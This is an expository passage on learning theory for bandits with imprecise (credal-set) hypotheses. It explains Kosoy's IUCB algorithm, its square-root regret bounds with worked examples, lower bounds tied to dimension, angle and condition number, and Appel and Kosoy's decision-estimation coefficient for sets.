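Kosoy's algorithm is called IUCB, for "imprecise upper confidence bound". We write $f^z(a)$ for the guaranteed value of arm $a$ under the hypothesis with vector $z$. The algorithm keeps a set $C$ of hypotheses not yet refuted and works in cycles.

1. At the start, $C$ contains every hypothesis in the class.
2. From $C$, take the hypothesis $z$ whose best arm has the highest guaranteed value, and select that arm $a$.
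3. Play $a$ again and again, keeping the average outcome $\bar y$ of this run. Let $\delta(z')$ be the distance from a hypothesis $z'$ to the nearest vector that fits $\bar y$ exactly. Stop after $\tau$ rounds, as soon as

$$\max_{z'\in C}\delta(z')\;\ge\;2(D_Z+1)\,\frac{\eta}{\sqrt\tau}.$$

4. Discard every $z'$ with $\delta(z')>\eta/\sqrt\tau$, and return to step 2.

The average of $\tau$ noisy outcomes typically differs from its expectation by order $1/\sqrt\tau$, and the parameter $\eta$ sets how much of this error the algorithm tolerates before it discards a hypothesis. A cycle ends only when the worst-fitting hypothesis is off by $2(D_Z+1)$ times that tolerance, so every completed cycle cuts deeply into $C$. The hypothesis that the learner is acting on may remain in $C$, and the learner may then choose it again.

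Let $v^*$ be the best guaranteed value under a true hypothesis that is still in $C$, and let $d$ be the distance from $\bar y$ to the nearest expected outcome that the chosen hypothesis $z$ allows. The average reward over the run satisfies

$$\frac1\tau\sum_t r_t\;\ge\;r(a,\bar y)\;\ge\;f^z(a)-d\;\ge\;v^*-d.$$

The first inequality is convexity. The second holds because the reward is at least $f^z(a)$ at every outcome that $z$ allows, and the reward at $\bar y$ can be lower by at most $d$. The third holds because the learner chose the most promising hypothesis in $C$, and $C$ contained a true one. The learner can therefore earn less than $v^*$ only if the outcomes depart from what its chosen hypothesis allows, which is evidence against that hypothesis.

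This argument requires both optimism about hypotheses and pessimism within each one. If the learner judged each hypothesis by its best case, nature could always give the worst reward the hypothesis allows. These outcomes would fit the hypothesis, so the learner would never have a reason to reject it. If the learner were instead pessimistic about hypotheses as well as within them, and chose the arm with the best worst case over all of $C$, it would behave like the merged agent that waits forever.

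Suppose there is no noise, so each outcome satisfies the true hypothesis's equations exactly, though nature still chooses freely among the solutions. Whenever the reward falls below what the chosen $z$ guarantees, the outcome $y$ must violate $F(a,z,y)=0$. The learner then keeps only hypotheses that satisfy this equation for the same $a$ and $y$. Because $z$ does not, the remaining hypotheses span a space of lower dimension. The true hypothesis is a nonzero vector and always survives, so the learner makes at most $D_Z-1$ such mistakes, however many arms there are and however long the task lasts.

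### Lines in a triangle

A small example shows what noise changes. In each round the outcome is 1, 2 or 3, and the learner bets on one of them, earning 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. The possible distributions form a triangle. At each corner one outcome is certain, and at the centre each outcome has probability 1/3. Each hypothesis is a straight line through the centre and allows every distribution on that line, whatever the learner bets on.

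Three of these lines are parallel to a side of the triangle. Each fixes the probability of one outcome at 1/3 and leaves the split between the other two open, so a bet on the fixed outcome guarantees 1/3. No line guarantees more, since nature can always choose the centre. The other lines guarantee less, and on a line through a corner no bet guarantees anything. In the notation above, a line is the set of $y$ with $z\cdot y=0$ for some $z$ whose coordinates sum to 0, so $D_Z=2$ and $D_W=1$.

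Suppose the true line is the one that fixes outcome 2. At the start, three hypotheses tie for the highest guaranteed value. The learner happens to pick the line that fixes outcome 1, and bets on 1. The table shows what happens next under different choices by nature. Here $\eta=3$, misfit is the ordinary distance from the average outcome to a line, and we ignore random variation in the averages.

| Probabilities nature chooses | Reward per round | Rounds before the cut | Total loss relative to 1/3 |
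|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0 | 1,458 | 486 |
| 0.30, 0.33, 0.37 | 0.30 | 145,800 | 4,860 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | no cut | 0 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3 | 1,458 | −486 |

In the third row the learner never finds out that it has the wrong line, but it doesn't need to, because it earns as much as the true line guarantees. In the other rows the cut removes every line more than about ten degrees from the true one. The true line has the highest guaranteed value of those that remain, so the learner now bets on 2. It can expect 1/3 in every later round, and no move allowed to nature can lower that.

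Nature can often do more damage with a smaller deviation, because the learner takes longer to detect it. If the learner loses $s$ per round, it needs about $162/s^2$ rounds to refute its hypothesis and loses about $162/s$ in total. But the task ends after $T$ rounds, so the total loss cannot exceed $sT$, which is small when $s$ is very small. The two limits are equal when $s=\sqrt{162/T}$, where the loss is about $12.7\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, that is about 12,700, or 0.013 per round. The square root in the general bound comes from this trade-off between the size of a deviation and the time needed to detect it.

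Exp3 would also do well here, since there are only three bets. But the example shows why a robust bandit's outcomes need to contain more information than the reward. When a bet on 1 loses, the learner can't tell from the reward whether 2 or 3 came up, and without knowing that, it could not locate the line.

### The square-root bound

For any hypothesis in the class that is true, Kosoy proves that the expected regret of IUCB over $T$ rounds is at most

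$$\tilde O\Big(\frac RS\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\,\sqrt T+D_Z^2\,C\Big),$$

where $C$ here stands for the range of the reward and $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. The number $R$ is the length of the longest hypothesis vector, and $S$ measures how sharply the flats cut through the boundary of the outcome set; a bound of this kind cannot do without either. The journal version adds a bound that holds with probability $1-\delta$ and is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$.

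The number of arms and their dimension don't appear in the bound, because IUCB only plays arms that are best under some hypothesis. For an ordinary linear bandit with $d$ features, the bound becomes $d^2\sqrt T$, which is a factor of $d$ worse than specialised algorithms achieve.

The coefficient can be very large. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor sets the monthly doses of several medicines for a patient with three symptoms. The probability of symptom A depends on the doses through a known formula with one unknown, patient-specific constant. The probability of symptom C depends on the doses and on which of the other symptoms are present, with four more unknown constants. Symptom B may depend on the patient's history in ways nobody understands, so the hypotheses don't constrain it. Here $D_Z=10$, $D_W=5$, $S=1$ and $R$ is at most 12, so the coefficient of $\sqrt T$ is about 4,600 even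 without constants and logarithms. The bound on average regret falls below 1 only after about 21 million months. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for a single patient, though the algorithm may do far better than its bound.

Appel and Kosoy later used a different method to improve the dependence on the dimension from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. Neither result guarantees anything about running time. Kosoy and Pathak point this out for IUCB, which must search all remaining hypotheses for the most promising one at the start of each cycle.

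### Why the bound holds

The proof has to show that the learner rarely discards the true hypothesis, that it doesn't lose too much in any one cycle, and that it loses a substantial amount in only a few cycles.

During a run with one arm, every expectation that nature chooses lies on the same flat, so their average does too. The outcomes' random deviations from these expectations have mean zero given the past, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds their sum. The average outcome therefore stays within about $D_W^{5/6}/\sqrt\tau$ of the true flat with high probability. The exponent $5/6$ comes from a theorem by Giannopoulos on how closely a sum of absolute values can approximate an arbitrary norm in $D_W$ dimensions. If $\eta$ is of order $R\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt{\ln (C D_W T)}$, then with high probability no cut removes the true hypothesis.

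For the loss within a cycle, the earlier chain of inequalities gives at most $\tau d$. The distance $d$, measured between outcomes, is at most of order $1/S$ times the misfit $\delta$, measured between hypotheses. One round before the cycle ended, the stopping rule had not yet triggered, so every misfit was still below $2(D_Z+1)\eta/\sqrt{\tau-1}$. The loss in the cycle is therefore of order

$$\frac{D_Z\,\eta}{S}\,\sqrt\tau,$$

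apart from the last round, which adds at most the range of the reward.

To count the cycles, Kosoy tracks the volume of the convex hull of the remaining hypotheses. Each cut reduces the hull's extent in some direction by a factor of at least $2(D_Z+1)$, which removes at least $1/e^2$ of the volume, or about 13.5%. The factor has to grow with the dimension because a pointed body in high dimensions has very little of its volume near the tip, so a cut by a constant factor might remove only a tip and almost no volume.

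As the volume keeps shrinking this way, the set soon becomes thinner than about $1/\sqrt T$ in some direction. Disagreement that small no longer matters over $T$ rounds, so the proof treats the set as flat in that direction and continues the count in one dimension fewer. This reduction happens at most $D_Z$ times, with at most order $D_Z\ln T$ cuts between consecutive reductions. Therefore, at most order $D_Z^2\ln T$ cycles have a substantial loss.

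The lengths of these cycles add up to at most $T$. For $n$ cycles, the sum of the square roots of their lengths is largest when all are equally long, and it is then $\sqrt{nT}$. Putting in the number of cycles gives a total loss of order

$$\frac{D_Z\,\eta}{S}\cdot D_Z\sqrt{T\ln T},$$

which is the stated bound once $\eta$ is written out.

The proof measures the misfit $\delta$ in a slightly larger space than $Z$, which also contains constraints shifted by a constant. In the triangle, an average outcome just off the centre lies on exactly one of the lines. Without the larger space, the algorithm would treat that outcome as strong evidence for that line, although it is almost as close to all the others.

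### When the best arm stands out

The 2024 thesis also gives a bound that grows only logarithmically in $T$ when a positive gap separates the best arm from the rest. The reasoning is simplest under a strong form of this condition, where every other arm the learner might play has an expected reward of at most $v^*-g$, whatever nature does within the true hypothesis.

A learner that plays a wrong arm then loses at least $g$ per round. Its chosen hypothesis guaranteed $v^*$ or more, so $s$ in the triangle's arithmetic is at least $g$, and evidence against the hypothesis builds up quickly. A cycle with a wrong arm lasts for order $\eta^2/g^2$ rounds and loses order $\eta^2/g$. The number of such cycles does not grow with $T$, because once the remaining hypotheses are close enough together, an optimistic choice must lose less than $g$ per round, and only the best arm does. The total loss depends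 on the horizon through $\eta^2$, which must grow like $\ln T$ to keep the risk of discarding the true hypothesis small over a longer task.

Even a wide gap between guaranteed values is not enough for this argument. In the triangle, a bet on outcome 1 guarantees 0 and a bet on outcome 2 guarantees 1/3. But nature can let the bet on 1 win with a probability just below 1/3 for any length of time, and the learner then needs a very long time to distinguish that probability from 1/3.

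## Which families of sets can be learned: dimension, angle and shape

IUCB, Kosoy's optimistic algorithm, has regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, but the coefficient of $\sqrt T$ can be anywhere from modest to very large. It depends mostly on three numbers that describe the hypothesis class, $D_Z$, $R$ and $S$. Any of them can make the coefficient large, even when every credal set in the class is narrow.

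### Three numbers for a class

$D_Z$ is the dimension of the space that holds the hypothesis vectors. It is usually larger than the number of unknowns. For example, the doctor's five patient-specific constants gave $D_Z=10$ because each constant adds two coordinates to the vector.

$S$ is the sine of an angle. For each arm, a hypothesis allows the expected outcomes on some flat $B$ that lie inside the outcome space $D$. Imagine walking along the flat until you are outside $D$, and then comparing two distances: how far you are from $D$, and how far you are from the part of the flat that lies inside $D$. In symbols, the sine is

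$$\sin(B,D)=\inf_{p\in B\setminus D}\frac{\operatorname{dist}(p,D)}{\operatorname{dist}(p,B\cap D)},$$

and $S$ is the smallest such value over all arms and hypotheses. If the flat leaves $D$ at a right angle, the ratio is 1. If it leaves at a very shallow angle, you can walk 100 metres and still be only one metre from $D$, so the ratio is 0.01. A flat that never leaves $D$, such as a single point inside it, counts as 1.

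Appel and Kosoy describe $R$ as a generalised condition number. In numerical work, a condition number compares how strongly a system of equations responds in its most and least sensitive directions. Here $R$ compares the responses of a hypothesis's equations across arms and hypotheses, and it is large when some responses are much stronger than others. Multiplying a hypothesis vector by a constant changes its length but not its meaning, so the scaling that makes $R$ smallest can be used to get the tightest bound.

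### Constraints that graze the edge

The following example shows why a small $S$ is harmful. Suppose the outcome is a point in a disc of radius 1, where the horizontal coordinate is the reward and the vertical coordinate, or height, is another quantity the learner observes. A hypothesis fixes the expected height at $h$ but does not specify the reward. The allowed expectations then form a horizontal chord, and the guaranteed reward is $-\sqrt{1-h^2}$, at the chord's left end. The table shows how much this guarantee changes if the true $h$ is 0.005 lower than the learner thinks.

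| Expected height $h$ | Sine of the angle at the edge | Guaranteed reward | Shift if $h$ is 0.005 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.00001 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.004 |
| 0.995 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.041 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Near the top of the disc, lowering the chord slightly makes it much longer. In general, an error of $\delta$ in a constraint can move the allowed outcomes by about $\delta/S$.

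Suppose a second arm always gives a reward of −0.05. A learner who believes $h=1$ expects at least 0 from the first arm and plays it. If the height is really 0.995, nature can keep the first arm's reward at −0.1, so the learner loses 0.05 per round. The only other sign of the mistake is a difference of 0.005 in the average height. The factor $1/S$ in IUCB's bound arises because the algorithm detects errors in the constraints, while its loss depends on the resulting errors in the outcomes.

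Kosoy shows that, for a unit ball of any dimension, a flat at distance $h$ from the centre has a sine of at least $\sqrt{1-h^2}$. In their work on computation, Kosoy and Pathak admit only hypotheses whose sine is at least a cutoff fixed in advance. Their regret bound grows polynomially with the inverse of the cutoff, so lowering the cutoff to admit almost-tangent hypotheses weakens the guarantee for the whole class.

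### What no learner can avoid

A large coefficient in an upper bound may only mean that the algorithm or its proof is poor. So in the 2024 thesis, Kosoy also proved lower bounds, which apply to every learner.

One of them is that regret must be at least of order $D_Z\sqrt T$ for some classes, which carries over from ordinary linear bandits. Suppose each of $D_Z$ features has a weight of either $+1/\sqrt T$ or $-1/\sqrt T$, and the learner chooses a sign for each feature in every round, earning more when the signs match. With ordinary reward noise, $T$ rounds are barely enough to tell one such weight from its opposite, so the learner gets a good share of the signs wrong for much of the task. Each wrong sign adds $2/\sqrt T$ to the regret per round, or $2\sqrt T$ over the whole task if never corrected, and there are $D_Z$ signs to learn.

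A different construction shows that $R$ cannot be dropped. No bound of the form $T^p$ with $p<1$ can hold for all classes with a given dimension and angle if its coefficient ignores $R$. A simple class shows how this can happen even without Knightian uncertainty about the average reward. Let arms and hypotheses be unit vectors in a space of a dozen dimensions, and let hypothesis $\theta$ fix the expected reward of arm $x$ at exactly

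$$\frac{\delta}{1+\delta-\theta\cdot x}.$$

Multiplying out the denominator turns this into an equation that is linear in the hypothesis and in the outcome, which is the kind IUCB handles. The sine is 1 because each arm has a single expected reward. With $\delta=0.01$, the best arm, $x=\theta$, has an expected reward of 1, but an arm at right angles to it has an expected reward of about 0.01. To get at least half the maximum, the learner has to choose an arm within about eight degrees of $\theta$.

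If individual rewards are $+1$ or $-1$, the rewards from almost every arm look like fair coin flips, and detecting an average reward of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 rounds. Until then the learner can do little better than guess and loses nearly 1 per round. The number multiplying the outcome in the equation is 0.01 at the best arm and 2.01 at the opposite one, so $R$ is about 100. For any horizon $T$, if $\delta$ is somewhat below $1/\sqrt T$, the learner can still do little better than guess at the last round, so its average regret never becomes small.

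The lower bound for small $S$ needs a longer argument because it raises the question of which kinds of claim a hypothesis should make. Appel and Kosoy's upper bound has the right dependence on $D_Z$, but the best exponents for $R$ and $S$ are unknown, as is whether regret must grow with the number of equations, $D_W$. In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, Kosoy suspects that one of the parameters would become unnecessary in a variant of the theory that uses signed distributions, which allow negative probabilities.

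### "At least this much" and "exactly this much"

For classes with $S$ near zero, Kosoy proves that regret can grow as fast as

$$T^{(D-3)/(D-1)},$$

where $D$ is a dimension. The exponent is 0.5 for $D=5$, 0.8 for $D=11$ and 0.9 for $D=21$. The argument is easiest to follow in the limit, where $S$ reaches zero and the allowed expectations form half-spaces, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The hypotheses then amount to inequalities.

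Let arms and hypotheses again be unit vectors, now in $D$ dimensions. Under hypothesis $\theta$, the expected reward of arm $x$ is at least $\theta\cdot x$, and the learner sees only the reward. If $\theta$ is true, arm $x=\theta$ always gives reward 1. Nature gives reward exactly $1-\varepsilon$ for every arm with $\theta\cdot x\le1-\varepsilon$, since the hypothesis allows that reward for these arms.

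The learner tries an arm and receives $1-\varepsilon$. This rules out the hypotheses that promised more for that arm, and those lie within an angle of about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of it. About all the others it learns nothing, since they all allow a reward of $1-\varepsilon$ there. It has to search the sphere patch by patch, and the number of patches is of order $\varepsilon^{-(D-1)/2}$. If $T$ is a suitable fraction of that number, the learner probably won't find the right patch in time and will lose $\varepsilon$ in almost every round. Its total loss is then of order

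$$\varepsilon T= T^{\,1-2/(D-1)}=T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}.$$

In 21 dimensions with $\varepsilon=0.1$, one patch covers about six billionths of the sphere, so after 80 million rounds the learner has ruled out less than half of the sphere.

If "at least" is replaced with "exactly", the expected reward of arm $x$ equals $\theta\cdot x$, and the problem becomes an ordinary linear bandit. Without noise, 21 trials of suitable arms determine $\theta$. With noise, average regret falls to about 0.1 after tens of thousands of rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. A disappointing reward rules out only a small patch of hypotheses under the inequality, but under the equation it rules out all hypotheses except those on a lower-dimensional surface.

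Inequalities can be learned in any fixed dimension. A learner could run Exp3 on a grid with one arm in each patch. Balancing the fineness of the grid against the number of arms gives regret of order $T^{(D+1)/(D+3)}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is sublinear. But the exponent approaches 1 as the dimension grows, and so does the exponent in the lower bound. So no single power of $T$ below 1 bounds the regret for half-spaces in all dimensions, and a class with dozens of unknowns would be impossible to learn in practice.

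An equation can come close to an inequality without becoming one. Suppose the learner also sees a lamp in every round, and the hypothesis ties the probability that the lamp is lit to the reward:

$$\Pr(\text{lit})=\kappa\,\big(\mathbb E[r]-\theta\cdot x\big).$$

Since a probability can't be negative, the expected reward is at least $\theta\cdot x$. On a graph with the expected reward on the horizontal axis and the lamp's probability on the vertical axis, the constraint is a line with slope $\kappa$. It meets the bottom edge of the outcome space, where the probability is zero, at an angle whose sine is about $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 0.001 and the expected reward is 0.5 above its guaranteed level, the lamp lights about once in 2,000 rounds.

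Over a few hundred rounds, the lamp will probably stay dark, leaving the learner with only the inequality to learn from. Over millions of rounds, the learner can infer from the lamp how far the reward is above the guarantee, and therefore what the guarantee is. Regret then grows like $\sqrt T$ again, with a large coefficient. A small $S$ delays the $\sqrt T$ regime, and for any given horizon, a small enough $\kappa$ delays it past the end.

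Designers will often find it more natural to claim "at least" than "exactly", since it is more likely to be true. If a supplier delivers on time in at least 90% of weeks, a hypothesis that fixes the figure at exactly 90% becomes false as soon as the supplier does better. The lower bound is a reason to be cautious about inequalities with many unknown coefficients and a continuum of arms, but not to avoid inequalities everywhere. A few thresholds for one bridge cause no trouble, and Appel and Kosoy rely on half-space hypotheses in decision problems with finitely many states and actions.

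### When the learner sees only its reward

Half-spaces are so hard partly because the learner sees only its reward. An equation can then only fix the average reward or leave it open, so equations alone can express only stochastic bandits and hypotheses that guarantee nothing useful about some arms. Hypotheses between these two need an inequality.

Kosoy's device of recording each reward as a list of its powers offers a way round this. The learner gets no new information from it, but equations can now link the average reward to how widely rewards vary. Take rewards between −1 and 1 and record $r$ and $r^2$. The possible pairs of averages fill the region above the parabola $y_2=y_1^2$ and below the line $y_2=1$. Consider the hypothesis

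$$\mathbb E[r^2]=\mathbb E[r]-0.16.$$

This line crosses the parabola at 0.2 and 0.8, so the average reward can be anything between those values. If the average is $m$, the variance must be $(m-0.2)(0.8-m)$. For example, the reward could always be either 0.2 or 0.8, in unpredictable proportions.

Suppose the average reward in some stretch of rounds is 0.5. From this alone, a learner cannot tell a guarantee of 0.2 from a guarantee of 0.3. But if it knows that the upper limit is 0.8, it can tell them apart by the variance, which must be 0.09 for a guarantee of 0.2 and 0.06 for a guarantee of 0.3. This works even though nature never pushes the reward down to either guarantee, but only when the spread of rewards depends on their average in some such way. If rewards of every size can occur in any mixture, recording powers of the reward adds nothing.

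The same example shows that narrow sets can be harder to learn than wide ones, because narrowing the range brings the line closer to a tangent of the parabola. For the range from 0.2 to 0.8, the line meets the parabola at an angle whose sine is about 0.2. For a range from 0.49 to 0.51, the line barely enters the region, and the sine is about 0.01.

### Constraints with good angles

Many natural hypotheses about a finite list of outcomes involve no grazing angles. For such a list, the outcome space is a simplex, the set of all ways to divide a total probability of 1 among the outcomes. Kosoy measures the distance between two points in it by adding up the absolute differences between their probabilities.

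Kosoy shows that $S$ is 1 when each hypothesis fixes the probability of a single event. Suppose a hypothesis fixes the probability that the commuter is on time at 0.7 and allows any division of the remaining 0.3 between slightly late and very late. The point (0.7, 0.4, −0.1) is on this flat but outside the simplex. The nearest distributions are at distance 0.2, and one of them, (0.7, 0.3, 0), also satisfies the constraint. The two distances in the definition of the sine are equal because a point on the flat can always be turned into a distribution by moving probability only among outcomes inside the event or only among those outside it. $S$ is also 1 when each hypothesis fixes one conditional probability, such as the chance that the commuter is very late given that she is late.

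With several events, a repair that preserves one event's probability can change another's. Suppose the hypothesis fixes the probability of rain at 0.3 and the probability of roadworks at 0.3. A point with "probability" −0.1 for both together has 0.4 for rain alone, 0.4 for roadworks alone and 0.3 for neither. Reaching a real distribution takes a change of 0.2, but reaching one that keeps both probabilities at 0.3 takes a change of 0.4, so the ratio is 1/2. For $k$ events that are logically independent, meaning that every combination of them can occur, Kosoy proves that $S$ is at least $1/k$. This penalty is mild, since $S$ is still at least 0.05 for twenty such events, which need over a million distinct outcomes.

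For other equations on a simplex, the sine is at least $m$ if the hypothesis allows a distribution that gives every outcome probability at least $m$. In the betting example, every line through the centre of the triangle contains the distribution with three equal probabilities, so $S$ is at least 1/3 for that class.

Larger models can be built as chains, where each link constrains the distribution of one component of the outcome given the components before it. The sine of the whole chain is at least the smallest sine of any link, however long the chain is, so a designer can check the links one at a time. But for a chain of $n$ components, $R$ can be as large as $2n$ times the largest $R$ of any link. When a link fixes the expected outcome at a single point that varies linearly with the unknowns, its $R$ is at most 2.

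The doctor's three symptoms form such a chain. Every link either fixes a probability or leaves it completely open, which is why $S$ is 1, and the limit of 12 on $R$ is $2\times3\times2$. With these values, the improved bound of Appel and Kosoy,

$$\tilde O\Big(D_Z\big(\tfrac1S+1\big)R\sqrt{D_W T}\Big),$$

has a coefficient of about 540, ignoring constants and logarithms. Average regret is then certain to fall below 1 only after about 290,000 months, compared with 21 million under the bound for IUCB.

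## A general measure of difficulty for classes of sets

The bounds with $S$ and $R$ apply only to hypotheses made of linear equations. A designer using another class would need a new algorithm and a new proof. The 2025 theory of Appel and Kosoy covers any class of maps from actions to credal sets. It measures the difficulty of a class with one function, the decision-estimation coefficient, which gives an upper bound on the regret of a particular algorithm and a lower bound on the regret of every algorithm.

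### Models that the data cannot yet separate

The coefficient comes from ordinary learning theory, where each model gives one distribution per action and the class contains the true model. Foster, Kakade and colleagues introduced it in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) for learners whose actions determine what data they see. Such a learner must either get nearly the highest possible reward or find out something that will help it do so later. The coefficient measures how much regret remains when it does neither. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the coefficient also gives a lower bound on regret and determines how much the algorithm should explore.

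To say when two models are hard to tell apart, the theory uses the Hellinger distance. For distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ over finitely many outcomes, its square is

$$D_H^2(\mu,\nu)=1-\sum_o\sqrt{\mu(o)\,\nu(o)},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, defined the coefficient at radius $\varepsilon$, for a class $\mathcal M$ and a current estimate $\overline M$, as

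$$\min_{p}\;\max_{M\in\mathcal M}\Big\{\max_{a'}f^M(a')-\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[f^M(a)]\;:\;\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\overline M(a),M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

The learner chooses a distribution $p$ over actions. An adversary then picks the model with the most regret under $p$, but only from models that would produce nearly the same data as the estimate if the learner drew its actions from $p$.

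Suppose the commuter has ten routes and estimates that each gets her there on time with probability 0.5. In each rival model, one route's probability is higher by $\Delta$. The squared distance between probabilities of 0.5 and $0.5+\Delta$ is about $\Delta^2/2$, and if she spreads her trips evenly, only a tenth of them test any given route. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a rival model can therefore have $\Delta$ as large as 0.045 and still look like the estimate. Her regret under that model is nine tenths of $\Delta$, or about 0.04 per day. An uneven spread would increase her regret, because the adversary would improve whichever route she tries least.

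The natural radius for a task of $T$ rounds is about $1/\sqrt T$. Squared distances roughly add up over rounds, and at this radius their total stays near 1, so even the complete record may not be enough to tell the models apart. For 10,000 days, this radius is the $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 used above. The total regret is then about 400, which is consistent with the known order $\sqrt{KT}$ for $K$ arms. Foster and colleagues proved that, up to logarithmic factors and under mild conditions, every algorithm has regret of at least $T$ times the coefficient at this radius. They also gave an algorithm whose regret is at most about $T$ times the coefficient at radius $\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal M|/T}$, where $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of models.

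For most well-studied classes, the coefficient is proportional to $\varepsilon$, which leads to regret of order $\sqrt T$. It shrinks more slowly with $\varepsilon$ when the learner knows less about how the arms are related. If the arms fill a ten-dimensional cube and the learner knows only that the expected reward changes gradually from arm to arm, the coefficient shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/6}$ and regret grows like $T^{11/12}$.

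### What changes when models are sets

A single distribution fits a credal set when it lies inside the set, so Appel and Kosoy measure distance in one direction only. The distance from a set $\Psi$ to a set $\Phi$ is

$$D_H(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D_H(\mu,\nu),$$

which is zero exactly when $\Psi$ lies inside $\Phi$. Take the hypothesis that the bridge is on time with probability between 0.6 and 0.8. An estimate of 0.7 is at distance zero from it, and an estimate of 0.5 has a squared distance of 0.005, measured to the nearest end of the range. If one measured from the hypothesis to the estimate instead, the hypothesis would look wrong for as long as nature kept to 0.7, since it also allows 0.6 and 0.8. Yet it would be true.

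The regret term changes as well. The agent's actual reward may exceed the guaranteed value $f^M(a)$, and regret should depend on the actual reward. The agent doesn't know this reward either, so the theory uses the reward predicted under the agent's current estimate $\overline M$, and regret becomes $\max f^M-f^{\overline M}(a)$. The theory then has to deal separately with estimates that predict too much reward.

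The remaining change concerns the cutoff at $\varepsilon^2$. In the ordinary definition, a model just beyond the cutoff drops out entirely. Appel and Kosoy could not carry the corresponding algorithm over to sets, because they could prove nothing about its regret against hypotheses beyond the cutoff. They therefore made the cutoff gradual. Their "fuzzy" coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\overline M)=\min_{p}\;\max_{\mu}\Big\{\mathbb E_{M\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\big[\max f^M-f^{\overline M}(a)\big]\;:\;\mathbb E_{M\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\overline M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\},$$

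where $\mu$ assigns weights to hypotheses and the weights add up to at most 1.

The agent first decides how often to take each action. An adversary then spreads its weight over the hypotheses so that their weighted squared distance from the estimate is at most $\varepsilon^2$. The coefficient is the largest weighted regret that the adversary can cause against the agent's best choice. A hypothesis at squared distance $2\varepsilon^2$ can have a weight of at most one half, so at most half its regret counts, and at $10\varepsilon^2$ at most a tenth counts.

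One can also replace the budget with a price. The "offset" coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}^o_\gamma(\mathcal H,\overline M)=\min_p\max_{M\in\mathcal H}\Big(\max f^M-\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[f^{\overline M}(a)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\overline M(a)\to M(a))\big]\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is the amount of regret that the agent will accept for one unit of information. For a compact class (roughly, one that includes its own limits), the fuzzy coefficient is the smallest value of $\max(\mathrm{dec}^o_\gamma,0)+\gamma\varepsilon^2$ over all $\gamma$. With the ordinary sharp cutoff, this expression is only an upper bound. The equality is useful because the offset version is often easier to calculate.

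The coefficient $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)$ of a class is its value for the worst possible estimate. This estimate can always be an ordinary model with one distribution per action, even though the hypotheses are sets. If the agent's estimate were a set, replacing it with the member that gives the lowest expected reward would leave the regret terms unchanged. That member can't be further from a hypothesis than the whole set was, so the replacement would only make the adversary's task easier.

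### The coefficient for acting or waiting

The earlier choice between acting and waiting is small enough to calculate in full. Waiting always gives 0.5. Under hypothesis A, acting gives 1 with probability at least 0.7, while under B that probability can take any value. The table shows what the agent should do at $\varepsilon=0.01$ for several estimates of the probability that acting gives 1.

| Estimated probability that acting pays | Share of rounds in which to act | Coefficient |
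|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 6.6% | 0.013 |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 0.013 |

With an estimate of 0.4, each attempt yields 0.1 less than waiting in expectation. The agent still makes an attempt about once in 15 rounds, because it could never learn that A was true if it only waited. These attempts account for half of the 0.013, and the other half comes from the weight the adversary can still give to A. With an estimate of 0.2, each attempt falls further short of waiting but gives stronger evidence about A, so the agent needs fewer of them. For every estimate, the coefficient is at most about $1.4\,\varepsilon$.

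If the designer merges A and B, only B remains and the coefficient is zero, since waiting always earns what B guarantees. A low coefficient means regret is easy to avoid, which can happen because the guarantees are poor. Widening the sets in one hypothesis therefore has two opposite effects. The hypothesis becomes harder to rule out because more estimates lie close to it, but the guarantee the agent has to match falls. Adding a hypothesis to a class never lowers the coefficient.

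### From estimates to decisions

The algorithm for sets is a version of Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D), which Foster and colleagues devised to turn any estimation method into a method for choosing actions. It takes four steps in each round $t$.

1. Form an estimate $\widehat M_t$ of what each action would lead to, based on the history so far.
2. Find the distribution $p_t$ over actions that attains the minimum in the fuzzy coefficient for this estimate, using the hypotheses still under consideration.
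3. Draw an action from $p_t$ and observe the outcome.
4. Discard every hypothesis whose total squared distance from the estimates has exceeded a limit $\beta$.

Two numbers describe the quality of the estimates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total squared distance from the estimates to any given true hypothesis stays below $\beta$. Also with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total reward that the estimates predict exceeds the total reward to be expected in the real environment by at most $\alpha$. Appel and Kosoy prove that, for $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$ and every $M$ in the class,

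$$\mathrm{Reg}(\text{E2D},M,T)\;\le\;2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta.$$

The proof divides the regret in each round into two parts. The first is the difference between the predicted and the actual expected reward, which adds up to at most $\alpha$. The second is the difference between the true hypothesis's guarantee and the predicted reward. In rounds where the squared distance between the estimate and the true hypothesis is at most $\varepsilon^2$, the second part is at most the coefficient. If the squared distance is $d^2>\varepsilon^2$, the adversary could still have given the true hypothesis a weight of $\varepsilon^2/d^2$, so the second part is at most $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ times the coefficient. This step needs the gradual cutoff, since a sharp one would give no bound for these rounds.

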